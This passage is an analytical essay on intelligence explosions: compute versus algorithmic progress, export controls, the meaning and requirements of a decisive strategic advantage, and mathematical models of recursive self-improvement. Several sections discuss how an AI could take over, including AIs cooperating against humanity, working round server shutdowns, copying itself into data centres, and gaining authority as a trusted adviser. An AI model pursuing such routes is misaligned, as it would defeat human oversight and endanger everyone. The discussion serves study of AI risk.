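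The dispute may depend on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale predicts the full-scale result, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-scale experiment. AI that kept getting better at such predictions could learn more from the same chips.

A METR experiment from July 2026 suggests that compute is not the only obstacle. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found some cheap improvements, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. That spending covered both experiments and running the agents, so more compute for either did little to help. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. But the agents' results come from a single run,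 and newer agents may not level off at the same point.

A better test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but acknowledge that it would be expensive. They suggest using AI agents in place of human teams to reduce the cost, or asking research managers whether they would make more progress with twice the staff or twice the compute.

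### Algorithms that need scale

Hardware and algorithms also can't be separated if an algorithm's value depends on how much hardware runs it. Gundlach and colleagues investigated this by trying to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other published improvements for less than another tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

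They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the main type of language model before the transformer, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, while most other improvements gave about the same advantage at every size.

Extending these trends to the compute budgets of notable 2023 models gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a 352-fold gain, and a better balance between model size and training data contributes a 3.7-fold gain. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The same improvements might give only a 20-fold gain in a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ operations. That is less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement,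 would give over ten years.

The finding gives architecture a much larger role than earlier work did. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, credited the transformer with about 20% of the algorithmic gains over nine years. It warned that this estimate might be too low if transformers also made it easier to use more compute, as the later experiments suggest they did.

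The 3,360 figure is an extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and small errors in the measured trends become large at 2023 scale. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, so part of the gap may come from poorly tuned LSTMs. The study ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and later reasoning models. I am more confident that some gains depend on scale than I am in any particular multiplier.

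This conclusion creates a problem for estimates of r. Suppose a company trains the same improved transformer every year, with more compute each time. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its algorithms would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but would show no improvement compared with an ordinary transformer, because they would stay twice as efficient. Historical measurements may therefore count some of the benefit of more chips as progress in algorithms. If so, research on a fixed stock of chips would yield less than those measurements suggest.

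Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula, in which capability equals training compute times the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. If compute is 10, raising algorithmic quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing, so a company could not use any further discoveries its automated researchers made until it got more compute.

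The same economists reply that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because companies were building ever larger models. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers could look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The historical record can't refute this, because frontier companies have never had to work with fixed compute for long.

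Scale also affects how researchers make discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues note that an important new architecture may look unremarkable in a small test, or even worse than the old one. The small experiments that could keep the software loop going may therefore miss the ideas with the largest effects. Researchers could partly avoid this by testing how performance changes across several small scales, which is how Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage.

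### Secrecy, theft, export controls and detection

A company or a thief can copy an algorithm at almost no cost. The essential idea may fit in a few pages of code or in the memory of an employee who changes jobs. Rivals may also discover it independently. Chips are much harder to get, because a rival has to buy, smuggle or rent each one.

Model weights are somewhere between hardware and algorithms. A thief can copy the file, but producing it may have taken months on a huge number of chips. Stealing weights therefore gives the thief the result of a company's training compute, but not the compute to run the model. In the earlier example, a thief with 1% of the company's inference compute could run about 100 copies, not 10,000. Stolen training methods would also be worth less to a thief with little compute if their benefits depend on scale.

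This makes hardware a natural target for export controls, which are easier to apply because the chip industry is concentrated in a few companies and countries. Fewer chips mean fewer AI researchers, fewer experiments and smaller training runs. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow progress in algorithms too.

Export controls can't cap the number of AI researchers a country can run. Suppose a country has a tenth of its rival's chips and uses the same algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, in about two years the country will be able to run as many copies as its rival runs today. The rival will still be able to run ten times as many, so the controls preserve the ratio while both sides become more powerful. The controls also give the restricted country a strong reason to look for algorithms that work well on few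 chips.

Governments would probably notice an intelligence explosion that depended on industrial expansion, because data centres need land and electricity, and new chip factories take years to build. A software explosion could happen inside existing buildings with no change in the number of chips or the power they use, so an inspector who counted chips would not detect it even if the company's AI workforce grew tenfold.

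Outsiders can estimate software progress from the prices and test scores of public models, but this method fails if a company keeps its best systems for internal use. The published estimates already disagree widely. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of software progress would remove 45% of his model's uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs, more than all its other inputs combined. To measure that rate directly, inspectors would need internal records of how much compute each new system takes to reach the same test score.

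## What a decisive strategic advantage is and what it would take

Inspectors who knew exactly how fast a company's software was improving would still need to know how much improvement would let the company, or one of its systems, overpower everyone else. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination", according to Katja Grace's notes on his book for an online reading group (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014).

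### The parts of the definition

Because the domination has to be complete, the holder must be able to prevail over everyone else at once. A company stronger than any single government would not have a decisive strategic advantage if a few governments together could stop it.

The holder also has to act as a unit. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone such an advantage, because different people might control them. If a million companies each use a copy for their own business, nobody can direct all the copies at one goal. Grace adds that control of new technologies usually ends up divided in this way.

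Money, allies, territory and control of equipment count toward a decisive strategic advantage as much as technology does. Intelligence is enough by itself only if the holder can use it to get the other advantages it lacks.

Bostrom's definition has no minimum duration. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, whether a technology gives its holder such an advantage depends on the circumstances, so one sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also suggests that domination may require safety from both present and future attacks. A lead that rivals will close in a month is therefore decisive only if the holder can use that month to stop them.

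An actor can have a decisive strategic advantage without using it. Bostrom asks separately whether the holder would create a *singleton*, a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major coordination problems. He thinks a superintelligent AI would be more likely to create one than a group of people would. One person in the reading group attributed this difference to risk aversion. A government would probably refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction, but an AI that cared only about the average outcome might accept it.

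### Weaker kinds of advantage

Most leads in technology fall well short of this standard:

| Advantage | What the holder can do | What may still stop the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial lead | Outsell its competitors | Regulation, confiscation, or rivals who copy the product |
| Military superiority | Defeat a particular opponent | Other countries, or the cost of occupying territory |
| Major strategic advantage | Cause a global catastrophe | Survivors who fight back |
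| Decisive strategic advantage | Dominate the whole world | Its own decision not to |

In a guest contribution to Grace's notes, Christiano argues that small groups rarely turn a new technology into power over everyone else. They usually sell or license it, because it is worth more when more people use it. He estimates that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. It would then be equivalent to a team with $10 trillion, which he still considers a modest share of world output. A 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. By this standard, the 64-fold lead in the earlier example of two AI companies six months apart would be far too small, even if every gain in algorithmic efficiency produced an equal gain in productivity.

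One reader objected that a project would not need half the world's economy, since control of a strategically important part, such as the armed forces, might be enough. Christiano replied that a company with a dominant economic position was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's. A company can be the most productive in the world and still be unable to defend itself against force.

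*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) defines a weaker condition, the *major strategic advantage*, as enough power to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophe in this sense seriously damages human well-being around the world and kills at least ten million people. An AI that did this and destroyed itself in the process would have had a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one.

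The difference matters because an AI might try to take over long before it could be confident of succeeding. Sotala argues that even a slim chance would give it reason to try if waiting would make its chances worse. A failed attempt could kill millions of people, so protection against catastrophe has to be in place well before an AI is capable of domination.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. At no other time has just one nation been able to explode a nuclear bomb, according to the speaker in a Carnegie Council talk (2010) about the book *Red Cloud at Dawn*. The United States also had an enormous economic lead. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes a Europe in ruins, a Britain close to financial crisis and a Soviet Union busy with reconstruction, while the United States had come through the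 war relatively unharmed.

Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* presents the US nuclear monopoly as an opportunity to create a singleton. One option seriously discussed at the time was to build up the arsenal and then threaten to use it. But the United States had invented the bomb without having most of the other things it would have needed: enough bombs, reliable ways to deliver them, an army that could control the Soviet Union, time, and leaders willing to start the war.

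The American nuclear arsenal was small during the monopoly. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* lists 2 US warheads in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence Strategic bombing* explains that after Japan surrendered, the armed forces cared more about going home than about building bombs. A 1945 Army Air Forces study, described in Sandboxx's *Could America have taken over the world after WWII*, estimated that destroying the Soviet war machine would take at least 39 bombs. The United States did not have that many until 1948, and a 1949 report raised the estimate.

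Delivering the bombs would have been difficult too. American bombers could reach Moscow only from bases in Britain or farther east. The long-range B-36 entered service in June 1948, but Sandboxx notes that it was unreliable and not fully operational until 1951. The bombers also lacked fighter escorts, and their crews had little detailed information about targets.

Destroying Soviet cities would still not have given the United States control of the country. The two sides' conventional forces were roughly even, so the United States had no overwhelming army ready to occupy it. One member of Grace's reading group suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking in the first year and quickly replacing the bombs it used. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that an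 attack would probably have led it to overrun the rest of Europe. Nobody can test either account, but the second is more believable because the United States had only nine bombs.

It is not clear that American leaders wanted domination in any case. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy The futile strategy of atomic monopoly* reports that historians now agree that President Truman decided to use the bomb on Japan mainly to end the war. An older "revisionist" school held that he also wanted to influence Soviet policy, but that is a much more limited aim than ruling the world. Bostrom warns in *What is a Singleton?* that creating a singleton by force can be costly and risky when the opponents have significant powers, as the Soviet Union did.

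A longer monopoly might have removed some of these obstacles, since the number of warheads more than tripled between 1948 and 1949. But the Americans didn't know how much time they had. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the Soviet test of August 1949 surprised everyone, including the forecasters who had predicted its timing fairly well.

As an example on the other side, a member of Grace's reading group pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro each defeated an empire of millions, the Aztec and the Inca, with a few hundred men. Others replied that weapons were only part of the explanation, because the Spaniards also took leaders hostage, gained many local allies and brought diseases the population had no immunity to. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have human allies too. If so, we should not expect to predict whether an AI could win from its technical lead alone.

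### The argument that AI could reach the threshold

The case for an AI with a decisive strategic advantage has four premises:

1. Some set of abilities is enough for world domination.
2. An AI can have those abilities.
3. It can turn them into physical and political power.
4. Nobody stops it in time.

All four premises have to be true of the same system. If each has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 50% each, it is about 6%. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show how two people with fairly similar views of each premise can disagree strongly about the conclusion.

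However, the first premise requires only that some set of abilities is enough. Sotala calls such arguments *disjunctive*, meaning that any one of several routes could lead to the outcome. Showing that one route is impossible, for example because it depends on implausible nanotechnology, doesn't refute the premise.

### Whether any set of abilities is enough

Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers" includes AI research, hacking, persuasion, strategic planning, making money and developing weapons, all far beyond human level. Sotala thinks an AI might need much less, perhaps only a few *crucial capabilities* in areas such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation. According to the abstract of the longer chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe might appear anywhere between today's specialised systems and full superintelligence.

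José Luis Ricón considers a more serious objection in Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022). Even a very intelligent system can't predict random events such as the toss of a fair coin, and much of politics and war may be close to random. Ricón also considers Hitler, whom other writers cite as evidence that skilled persuasion can win control of a continent. Hitler's success depended on luck and on anger that many Germans already felt. Ricón thinks no persuader could have convinced them that paper clips were the only thing worth making.

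The blogger Curtis Yarvin, whose argument Ricón largely accepts, adds that intelligence has diminishing returns. He argues that the most useful patterns in the world are also the simplest, so people have already found most of them. For example, he thinks a system a hundred times as intelligent as a person would not understand addition much better.

A small advantage can still be valuable despite diminishing returns. Ricón quotes the writer Gwern Branwen's examples of a runner who wins by a fraction of a second and an investor who becomes a billionaire by beating the market by 1% a year. These contests have fixed rules, and the same small advantage counts again and again. In a war, an opponent who is losing can change the rules, so small advantages may not add up as reliably.

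Ricón nevertheless accepts the premise in a modest form. He imagines an organisation the size of Google whose employees can share thoughts directly, remember everything and think 100 times as fast as other people. He believes an AI equivalent to this organisation could threaten humanity's existence if it had enough time, even though the AI he imagines is no more persuasive than the best human con artist, makes no radical scientific discoveries and can't improve itself recursively. The example supports a major strategic advantage more directly than a decisive one, because an AI could threaten humanity's existence without being able to rule the world.

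### Human-level ability in many copies

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people. He assumes that around 2036 someone develops a system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more compute than running it. With the figures that Ricón attributes to him, training takes 10³⁰ operations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the compute used for training could run copies for a total of

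10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 320 million years

That is enough to run about 320 million copies for one year. Karnofsky notes that this would be more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, and could look for ways to run more copies on each chip. Karnofsky thinks that if people built such systems and the systems cooperated against humanity, they would be an opponent with human-level skills and a comparable population.

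Ricón replies that this calculation ignores memory. He checks it against GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, which he assumes needed 1,024 processors to train. If operations were the only limit, the same processors could run on the order of 100,000 copies. But GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes and each processor holds only 32, so all the processors together can hold about 90 copies of the weights. Even allowing for a hundredfold improvement, he gets thousands of copies, far fewer than several hundred million.

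The memory limit does reduce Karnofsky's number, but probably by less than Ricón suggests. AI companies routinely use one set of weights to serve many conversations at once, and only the temporary working memory for each conversation has to be separate. If we count each conversation as a worker, 90 sets of weights can do the work of far more than 90 people.

Ricón doesn't think the number of copies matters much, because a single fast system with a good memory and superior planning would be dangerous enough, however we count its parts. The number is also a poor measure of strength if the copies don't cooperate. They might not, given Salib's earlier argument that an AI's copies might compete with one another and Grace's point about separate owners. Karnofsky openly assumes cooperation at this stage and leaves the reasons for it to later essays.

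Some critics doubt the second premise for another reason. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls general intelligence a meaningless concept and expects only "better and better gadgets", each good at its own task. Ricón answers that an AI needs only the abilities that matter in a competition for resources and can use specialised programs for the rest, as people do.

### From ability to physical and political power

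An AI with every relevant ability might still be unable to do much. Ricón points out that a system in a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon rainforest could achieve nothing of interest, and that one sent to seventeenth-century London would not do much better. Such an AI becomes dangerous in a world where many people work, trade and communicate through computers.

Even in that world, progress in physical technology takes time. Ricón quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam's example of an AI that instantly designs a better chip for itself but then has to wait for a factory to make it. The writer Kevin Kelly similarly argues that nobody could learn how cells age just by reading every existing paper and thinking. Ricón concludes that without advanced nanotechnology, an AI would need either human cooperation or a large number of versatile robots to gain a meaningful advantage. He doubts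 that it could design good robots without physical trials and experts on site.

An AI that was far better than humans at finance might become rich without coming close to controlling a government. Ricón doubts that even Jeff Bezos could turn his fortune into equivalent political power. He also notes that the most successful quantitative investment funds earn around 40% a year only while they remain fairly small.

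The best reply is that people may do most of the conversion themselves. Karnofsky expects companies and governments to put AI to work throughout the economy because it is profitable, and eventually to let it operate robots and weapons. Sotala describes other ways an AI could gain authority without escaping. Its developers might give it control of a company because their competitors were doing the same. Or it might officially be only an adviser but have such a good record that no manager would risk rejecting its advice.

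In these cases, the physical obstacles matter much less, because factories, workers and legal rights are already in place. The remaining question is whether people could take the authority back. A board of directors can dismiss an adviser as long as someone else understands the business, but removing an AI system becomes harder once every department depends on it. If people have divided authority among many unrelated AI systems, that authority does not give any one of them a decisive strategic advantage.

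### Whether anyone could stop it in time

Many people expect a balance of power to prevent domination, because if several companies and governments have advanced AI, each can use its own systems against anyone who tries to take over. Karnofsky accepts this as a reasonable objection to many frightening scenarios, but not to one in which the AI systems cooperate with each other. In that case, he argues, the outcome depends on the total strength of the AIs compared with that of humans. This answer only works if the AIs cooperate. If they don't, the leader still has to overcome its rivals' systems, so a decisive strategic advantage also requires a large enough lead over them.

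Karnofsky also expects some warning signs but doubts that people would respond in time. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people who have long avoided hopeless fights can quickly join together once they see a chance of winning. He thinks the ability to switch off servers would make a takeover harder, but that a large population of AIs could probably find a way round it.

Ricón is more hopeful about containment, partly because the most capable models need too much hardware to run on a home computer. A system trying to copy itself would need space in a large data centre, so most of the useful compute would be safe if the few companies that own such centres protected them well. Reviewers of his essay were less confident. They argued that a system could spread its calculations over several sites with a tolerable loss of speed, and that developers might learn to compress models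 until they ran on weaker machines. Ricón's 2022 view that the data centres were already fairly secure also needs fresh evidence, because AI systems are now much better at cyberattacks.

Ricón argues more broadly that people can improve their odds in a conflict with AI. Better cybersecurity, better protection against epidemics and cooperation among the owners of large computing centres would raise the ability an attacker needed. AI researcher Ivan Vendrov objected that preparing the whole world for unsafe AI would cost far more than making the AI safe. Ricón agreed that safe systems would be preferable, but replied that stronger defences would also help against people who deliberately misused AI.

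### A combination of abilities, resources and access

Ricón compares the strength of an AI to that of an army, which depends on numbers, technology, morale, communications and supplies. One army can be stronger than another without being better in every respect. Similarly, an AI can have a dangerous mix of strengths without being smarter than people in every way, and a very intelligent AI can lack something essential.

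Suppose two governments have the same model. One runs a few hundred copies to answer letters from the public. The other runs ten million and has connected them to its factories, intelligence services and armed forces. The model gets the same test scores in both countries, but only the second government could be close to a decisive strategic advantage. Its lead would come from how many copies it runs and what they are connected to, rather than from greater intelligence or another round of self-improvement.

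Access can make up for a lack of ability. Sotala observes that whoever has the authority to use a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war without superhuman intelligence. Being able to do so would be enough for a major strategic advantage, but hardly for domination, because other nuclear powers could retaliate.

The threshold also depends on everyone else's defences. Sotala gives the example of biological weapons, where the ability an attacker would need depends on how well the world can protect itself. A model could therefore become more dangerous if defences weakened, even if its weights never changed.

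Existing evaluations measure only parts of this combination. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. That is strong evidence about one of the abilities on Bostrom's and Sotala's lists, but it doesn't establish that the model could plan for months, win allies, gather resources and keep power against determined opposition. Nobody has measured that broader ability. A useful measurement would have to specify how much compute the model has, what it controls and who is trying to stop it, because the same model could be harmless in one setting and close to the threshold in another.

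## Number of improvement rounds compared with the level reached

The level of capability a system needs for a decisive strategic advantage depends on how much compute it has, what it controls and who would resist it. A system could reach that level after many rounds of self-improvement, after one, or after none.

We can infer very little about the level an AI will reach from the number of times it improves itself unless we also know how much each round adds. The usual account of a dangerous AI still emphasises the number of rounds. For example, Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* describes a system that might improve itself many times and end up much smarter than the average human.

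### Three systems and one threshold

Three hypothetical AI systems each complete 100 standard research tasks a week on the same chips. We measure capability as tasks completed per week and set the threshold at 200. A real threshold also depends on resources and access, but using one number makes the comparison easier.

The *slowing* system gains 10% in its first round, and its gain halves in each later round. The *steady* system gains 10% in every round. The *one-step* system gains 150% in its first round and nothing afterwards.

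| Rounds completed | Slowing system | Steady system | One-step system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 250 |
| 2 | 115.5 | 121 | 250 |
| 4 | 119.9 | 146.4 | 250 |
| 8 | 121.3 | 214.4 | 250 |
| Infinitely many | About 121.4 | No limit | 250 |

The slowing system can improve itself forever without reaching 200, because the product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 and so on never exceeds about 1.21. The steady system crosses the threshold in its eighth round, and the one-step system in its first. Someone who judged danger by the number of rounds would rank the slowing system as the most dangerous, even though it never reaches the threshold.

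The result depends on the threshold. If the threshold were 120, the slowing system would cross it in its fifth round. If it were 1,000, the steady system would need 25 rounds and the one-step system would never reach it. The number of rounds therefore matters more when the threshold is far away relative to the gain from each round.

The count also depends partly on how developers group their improvements. Ten successive gains of 10% compound to slightly more than one gain of 150%. A company has completed ten rounds if each improvement helps the AI find the next one, but only one round if its staff find all ten with the old system's help and put them into one new model. The resulting model could be the same in both cases.

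### What happens when AI systems repeat a round

Several experiments have produced something like the slowing system. *TDD-Agent* (2026) tested three language models that wrote programs, ran tests and used the results to revise the programs. All three improved, but their gains had nearly stopped by the sixth or seventh round. The models revised programs, not themselves, so this is evidence about repeated revision in general.

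An AI can also complete many rounds with no apparent gain. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was still rewriting its own instructions after about 50 rounds. It kept replacing their vocabulary, while their length stayed at 200 to 300 words. The model had no way to detect that the changes weren't improving its behaviour.

Gains should shrink on a scale with a maximum because their total is limited. A program that scores 0.6 on a test with a maximum score of 1 can gain at most 0.4 over all future rounds. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, prove this and compare it with the behaviour of coding agents. In pilot runs, the rate of improvement collapsed almost immediately. They then gave agents four rounds to fix each of 55 real software problems. They also found that in 401 real development sessions, the amount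 of code changed fell steadily from one saved version to the next.

However, programmers who worked before AI tools existed show the same pattern, so the pattern may have little to do with the limits of AI. In the benchmark, the problems that remained after each round were also fewer and harder. A test score also has a maximum set by its designers, whereas the ability to do research may have no comparable limit.

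More agents don't necessarily raise the limit. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, choosing the best answer from several agents reaches the best single agent's limit sooner, but goes no higher. A majority vote could do better if the agents failed on different problems. But their 30 agents, all from one model family, tended to fail on the same problems, and a majority failed on 23 of the 55.

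The limit may rise if an improvement round changes the system that does the work. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suspect that an agent could extend what it can do by rewriting its scaffold while its weights stay fixed. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to a workshop, where better tools let the same hands do more, but only up to a point. They propose an experiment to test this but have not run it.

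Retraining the model can raise the limit too. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) describes SOAR, a system that alternates between searching for programs that solve abstract puzzles and retraining its model. With a 7-billion-parameter model and no retraining, results stopped improving after about 5,200 search attempts. With retraining, scores still levelled off in each round, but at a higher level in later rounds. Several rounds therefore reached scores that a longer first round could not. Repeated rounds may still have a final limit, and strategic advantage depends on whether that limit is above the threshold.

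### A threshold crossed with no self-improvement

A system could also cross the threshold in zero rounds. Suppose human researchers train a new model that can complete 210 tasks a week as soon as training ends. That model is over the threshold of 200 even if it never improves itself.

Soares and Bensinger consider a much more extreme version of this case. They argue that if the first general AI has a complicated and untidy mind, it might understand nanotechnology well enough to kill everyone before it understands itself well enough to improve itself. They describe this as the big change in their thinking over the decade before 2022. They think people might "fumble their way" to an AI with extraordinary abilities before it does much self-improvement.

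The success of deep learning prompted the change. In 2003 it was reasonable to guess that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it, but deep learning let them build capable systems while understanding much less. A system built this way might be excellent at engineering and still be unable to redesign itself.

This makes the zero-round case possible but doesn't show that it is likely. Soares and Bensinger still think the first general AI could become much more capable by working on its own architecture. Their nanotechnology example also assumes that an AI could solve hard physical problems mostly by thinking, which critics such as Kevin Kelly doubt. But that objection applies equally to an AI that has improved itself many times.

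Whether the number of improvement rounds is zero depends on which reading of recursive self-improvement we use. On the weakest reading, a new Claude model comes from a loop that has been running for some time. If a round requires an AI to design its successor alone, a training run that people direct could cross the threshold before the first round.

AlphaZero's improvement rounds are hard to count. It never designed a successor, but each better version produced the games that trained the next. Depending on the definition, it became superhuman at board games after no rounds or a great many, and its playing strength is the same under either count.

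Ordinary development could also plausibly produce a large gain, at least on some scales. Claude's average result in Anthropic's speed test rose more than tenfold in eleven months, while people still directed the company's research. The test doesn't measure the ability to dominate anyone, but the rise shows that a score can more than double without a fully autonomous loop.

Modest self-improvement could be enough as well. A system that completes 180 tasks a week needs a gain of just over 11% to reach 200. If people could still correct it at 180 but not at 200, one round of that size would put it beyond correction, whether or not it could keep improving afterward.

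### When repeated improvement leads to infinity

The number and length of rounds are essential to the separate question of whether capability could become infinite in finite time. Mathematicians call this a *singularity*. In the usual equation for fully automated research, it happens whenever r is greater than 1. That equation treats improvement as continuous, so each gain immediately helps produce the next.

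Real improvement happens in steps. An AI might find a better training method, but it can't benefit from a better successor until someone has trained one. Ord compares this to the squeal of feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If the two were 30 metres apart, the sound would take about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume would rise in distinct jumps.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the generation time of the nth round Tₙ and the capability it adds ΔAₙ. His theorem states that capability reaches a singularity if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

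- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

Ord calls the first condition the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps. It allows infinitely many rounds to finish before a certain date. Without it, the system completes only finitely many rounds by any date, so capability is still finite if each round adds a finite amount. The second condition, which Ord calls the *boundlessness condition*, ensures that the rounds eventually take capability past any given level.

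A singularity requires both conditions. The slowing system never reaches one, however quickly its rounds pass, because its total gain is limited. The steady system can gain without limit, but it never reaches a singularity if every round takes six months.

The gain from each round of improvement can shrink toward zero while the total grows without limit. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 2, but the total of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually exceeds any number. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues write that a system with shrinking gains must level off. This is true if "level off" means that each new gain becomes very small, but not if it means that the total must have a maximum.

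Ord uses two examples to show that a singularity depends little on the size of each gain. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability, A, by 2ᴬ. Capability grows enormously in each round, but there is no singularity because the rounds don't shorten quite fast enough. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n¹·⁰¹ units and adds only 1/n to capability, but the system still has a singularity.

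Suppose that both systems start with a capability of 1, time is in years, and the threshold is 1,000. The first goes from 1 to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and crosses the threshold after 22 months. The second takes about a century, and the number of rounds it needs has more than 400 digits. The first system is by far the more urgent danger, even though it has no singularity.

### Solomonoff's model with a minimum round length

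Ord's clearest example of shrinking rounds is a simplified version of a model from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Suppose AI researchers do all the work needed to make computers faster, and they run on those computers. Whenever computing speed doubles, the researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The total is

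2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Each round doubles computing speed, so both of Ord's conditions hold and speed becomes infinite after four years. But the tenth round would have to take about 34 hours and the twentieth about two minutes. In each of those rounds, the AI would have to design a new generation of computers, have them made and move onto them.

If every round has a minimum length, the infinity disappears:

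| Computing speed compared with the start | Round | No minimum | Minimum of 3 months | Minimum of 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 32 times | 5 | 3.9 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| 1,024 times | 10 | Just under 4 years | 5.25 years | 11 years |
| About 1 million times | 20 | Just under 4 years | 7.75 years | 21 years |
| Infinite | None | 4 years | Never | Never |

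If each round takes at least three months, speed after four years is 32 times its starting level instead of infinite. Speed still reaches a thousand times its starting level only about 15 months later than it would without the minimum, and the time to reach twice the starting speed doesn't change. The one-year minimum delays high speeds much more, so the length of the shortest possible round can matter a great deal even when nobody expects speed to become infinite.

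Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum time that a round of improvement takes. Designing a replacement for the most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades, and improving the main training process could take months. An agent might redesign its scaffold in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. A fast loop that changes only one part of AI development is therefore weak evidence that the whole process can become equally fast.

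The roboticist Hans Moravec found that an unlimited number of rounds could fit into a finite time even if speed grew more slowly than in the example, where it doubles each round. If the nth generation of computers were n² times as fast as the first, the rounds would take 2 years, 6 months, about 2.7 months and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If it were only n times as fast, the total would have no limit. In both cases, rounds would stop getting shorter once they reached a minimum length.

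Solomonoff's original model has no separate rounds. It describes a research community made up of people and AI, where c is the size of the community compared with the human community alone. Computing power per dollar, x, also starts at 1, and R is the rate of spending on AI:

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = k c

Under the first equation, AI researchers are added faster as computing gets cheaper, and under the second, computing gets cheaper faster as the community grows. Solomonoff chose k so that the cost of computing would halve every four years with human researchers alone. He calculated that c would become infinite after 4.6 years if one year's spending, at the starting price, bought as much capacity as the whole human community (R = 1). With a tenth of that spending it would take 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years.

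He didn't believe in the infinity because, he wrote, such a result in science usually means that the equations have stopped being valid. He settled for growth of at least 100 times in about 11 years. He compared this to giving humanity a century of inventions, from cars and rockets to nuclear weapons and computers, in a single year.

Even the factor of 100 depends on very fast growth near the end. In his equations, growth from 10 times the human community to 100 times takes about a year at the middle level of spending. If new computers took several years to design and build, that increase would take longer. His conclusion about a large scientific community could still be right, but his date would be too early.

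### Why a finite threshold needs no infinity

Growth can be very fast without reaching infinity in a finite time. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. Ord points out that this is faster than exponential growth but has no singularity. Capability is 2.4 times its starting level after four months and about 310 times after a year. A system with a threshold at twice its starting capability would cross it in the fourth month.

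Doubling time can be misleading here. If capability doubles, then quadruples, then rises sixteenfold in successive three-month rounds, its doubling time quickly approaches zero. Each round still takes three months, so the system will never have a singularity, but it could pass any finite threshold within a few rounds.

The infinities in these models usually reflect simplification rather than a forecast. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* notes that one of Bostrom's growth equations has a singularity at 18 months, although Bostrom says intelligence can't be infinite and that his equations are only illustrations. Even Ray Kurzweil, the writer best known for predicting a technological singularity, doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

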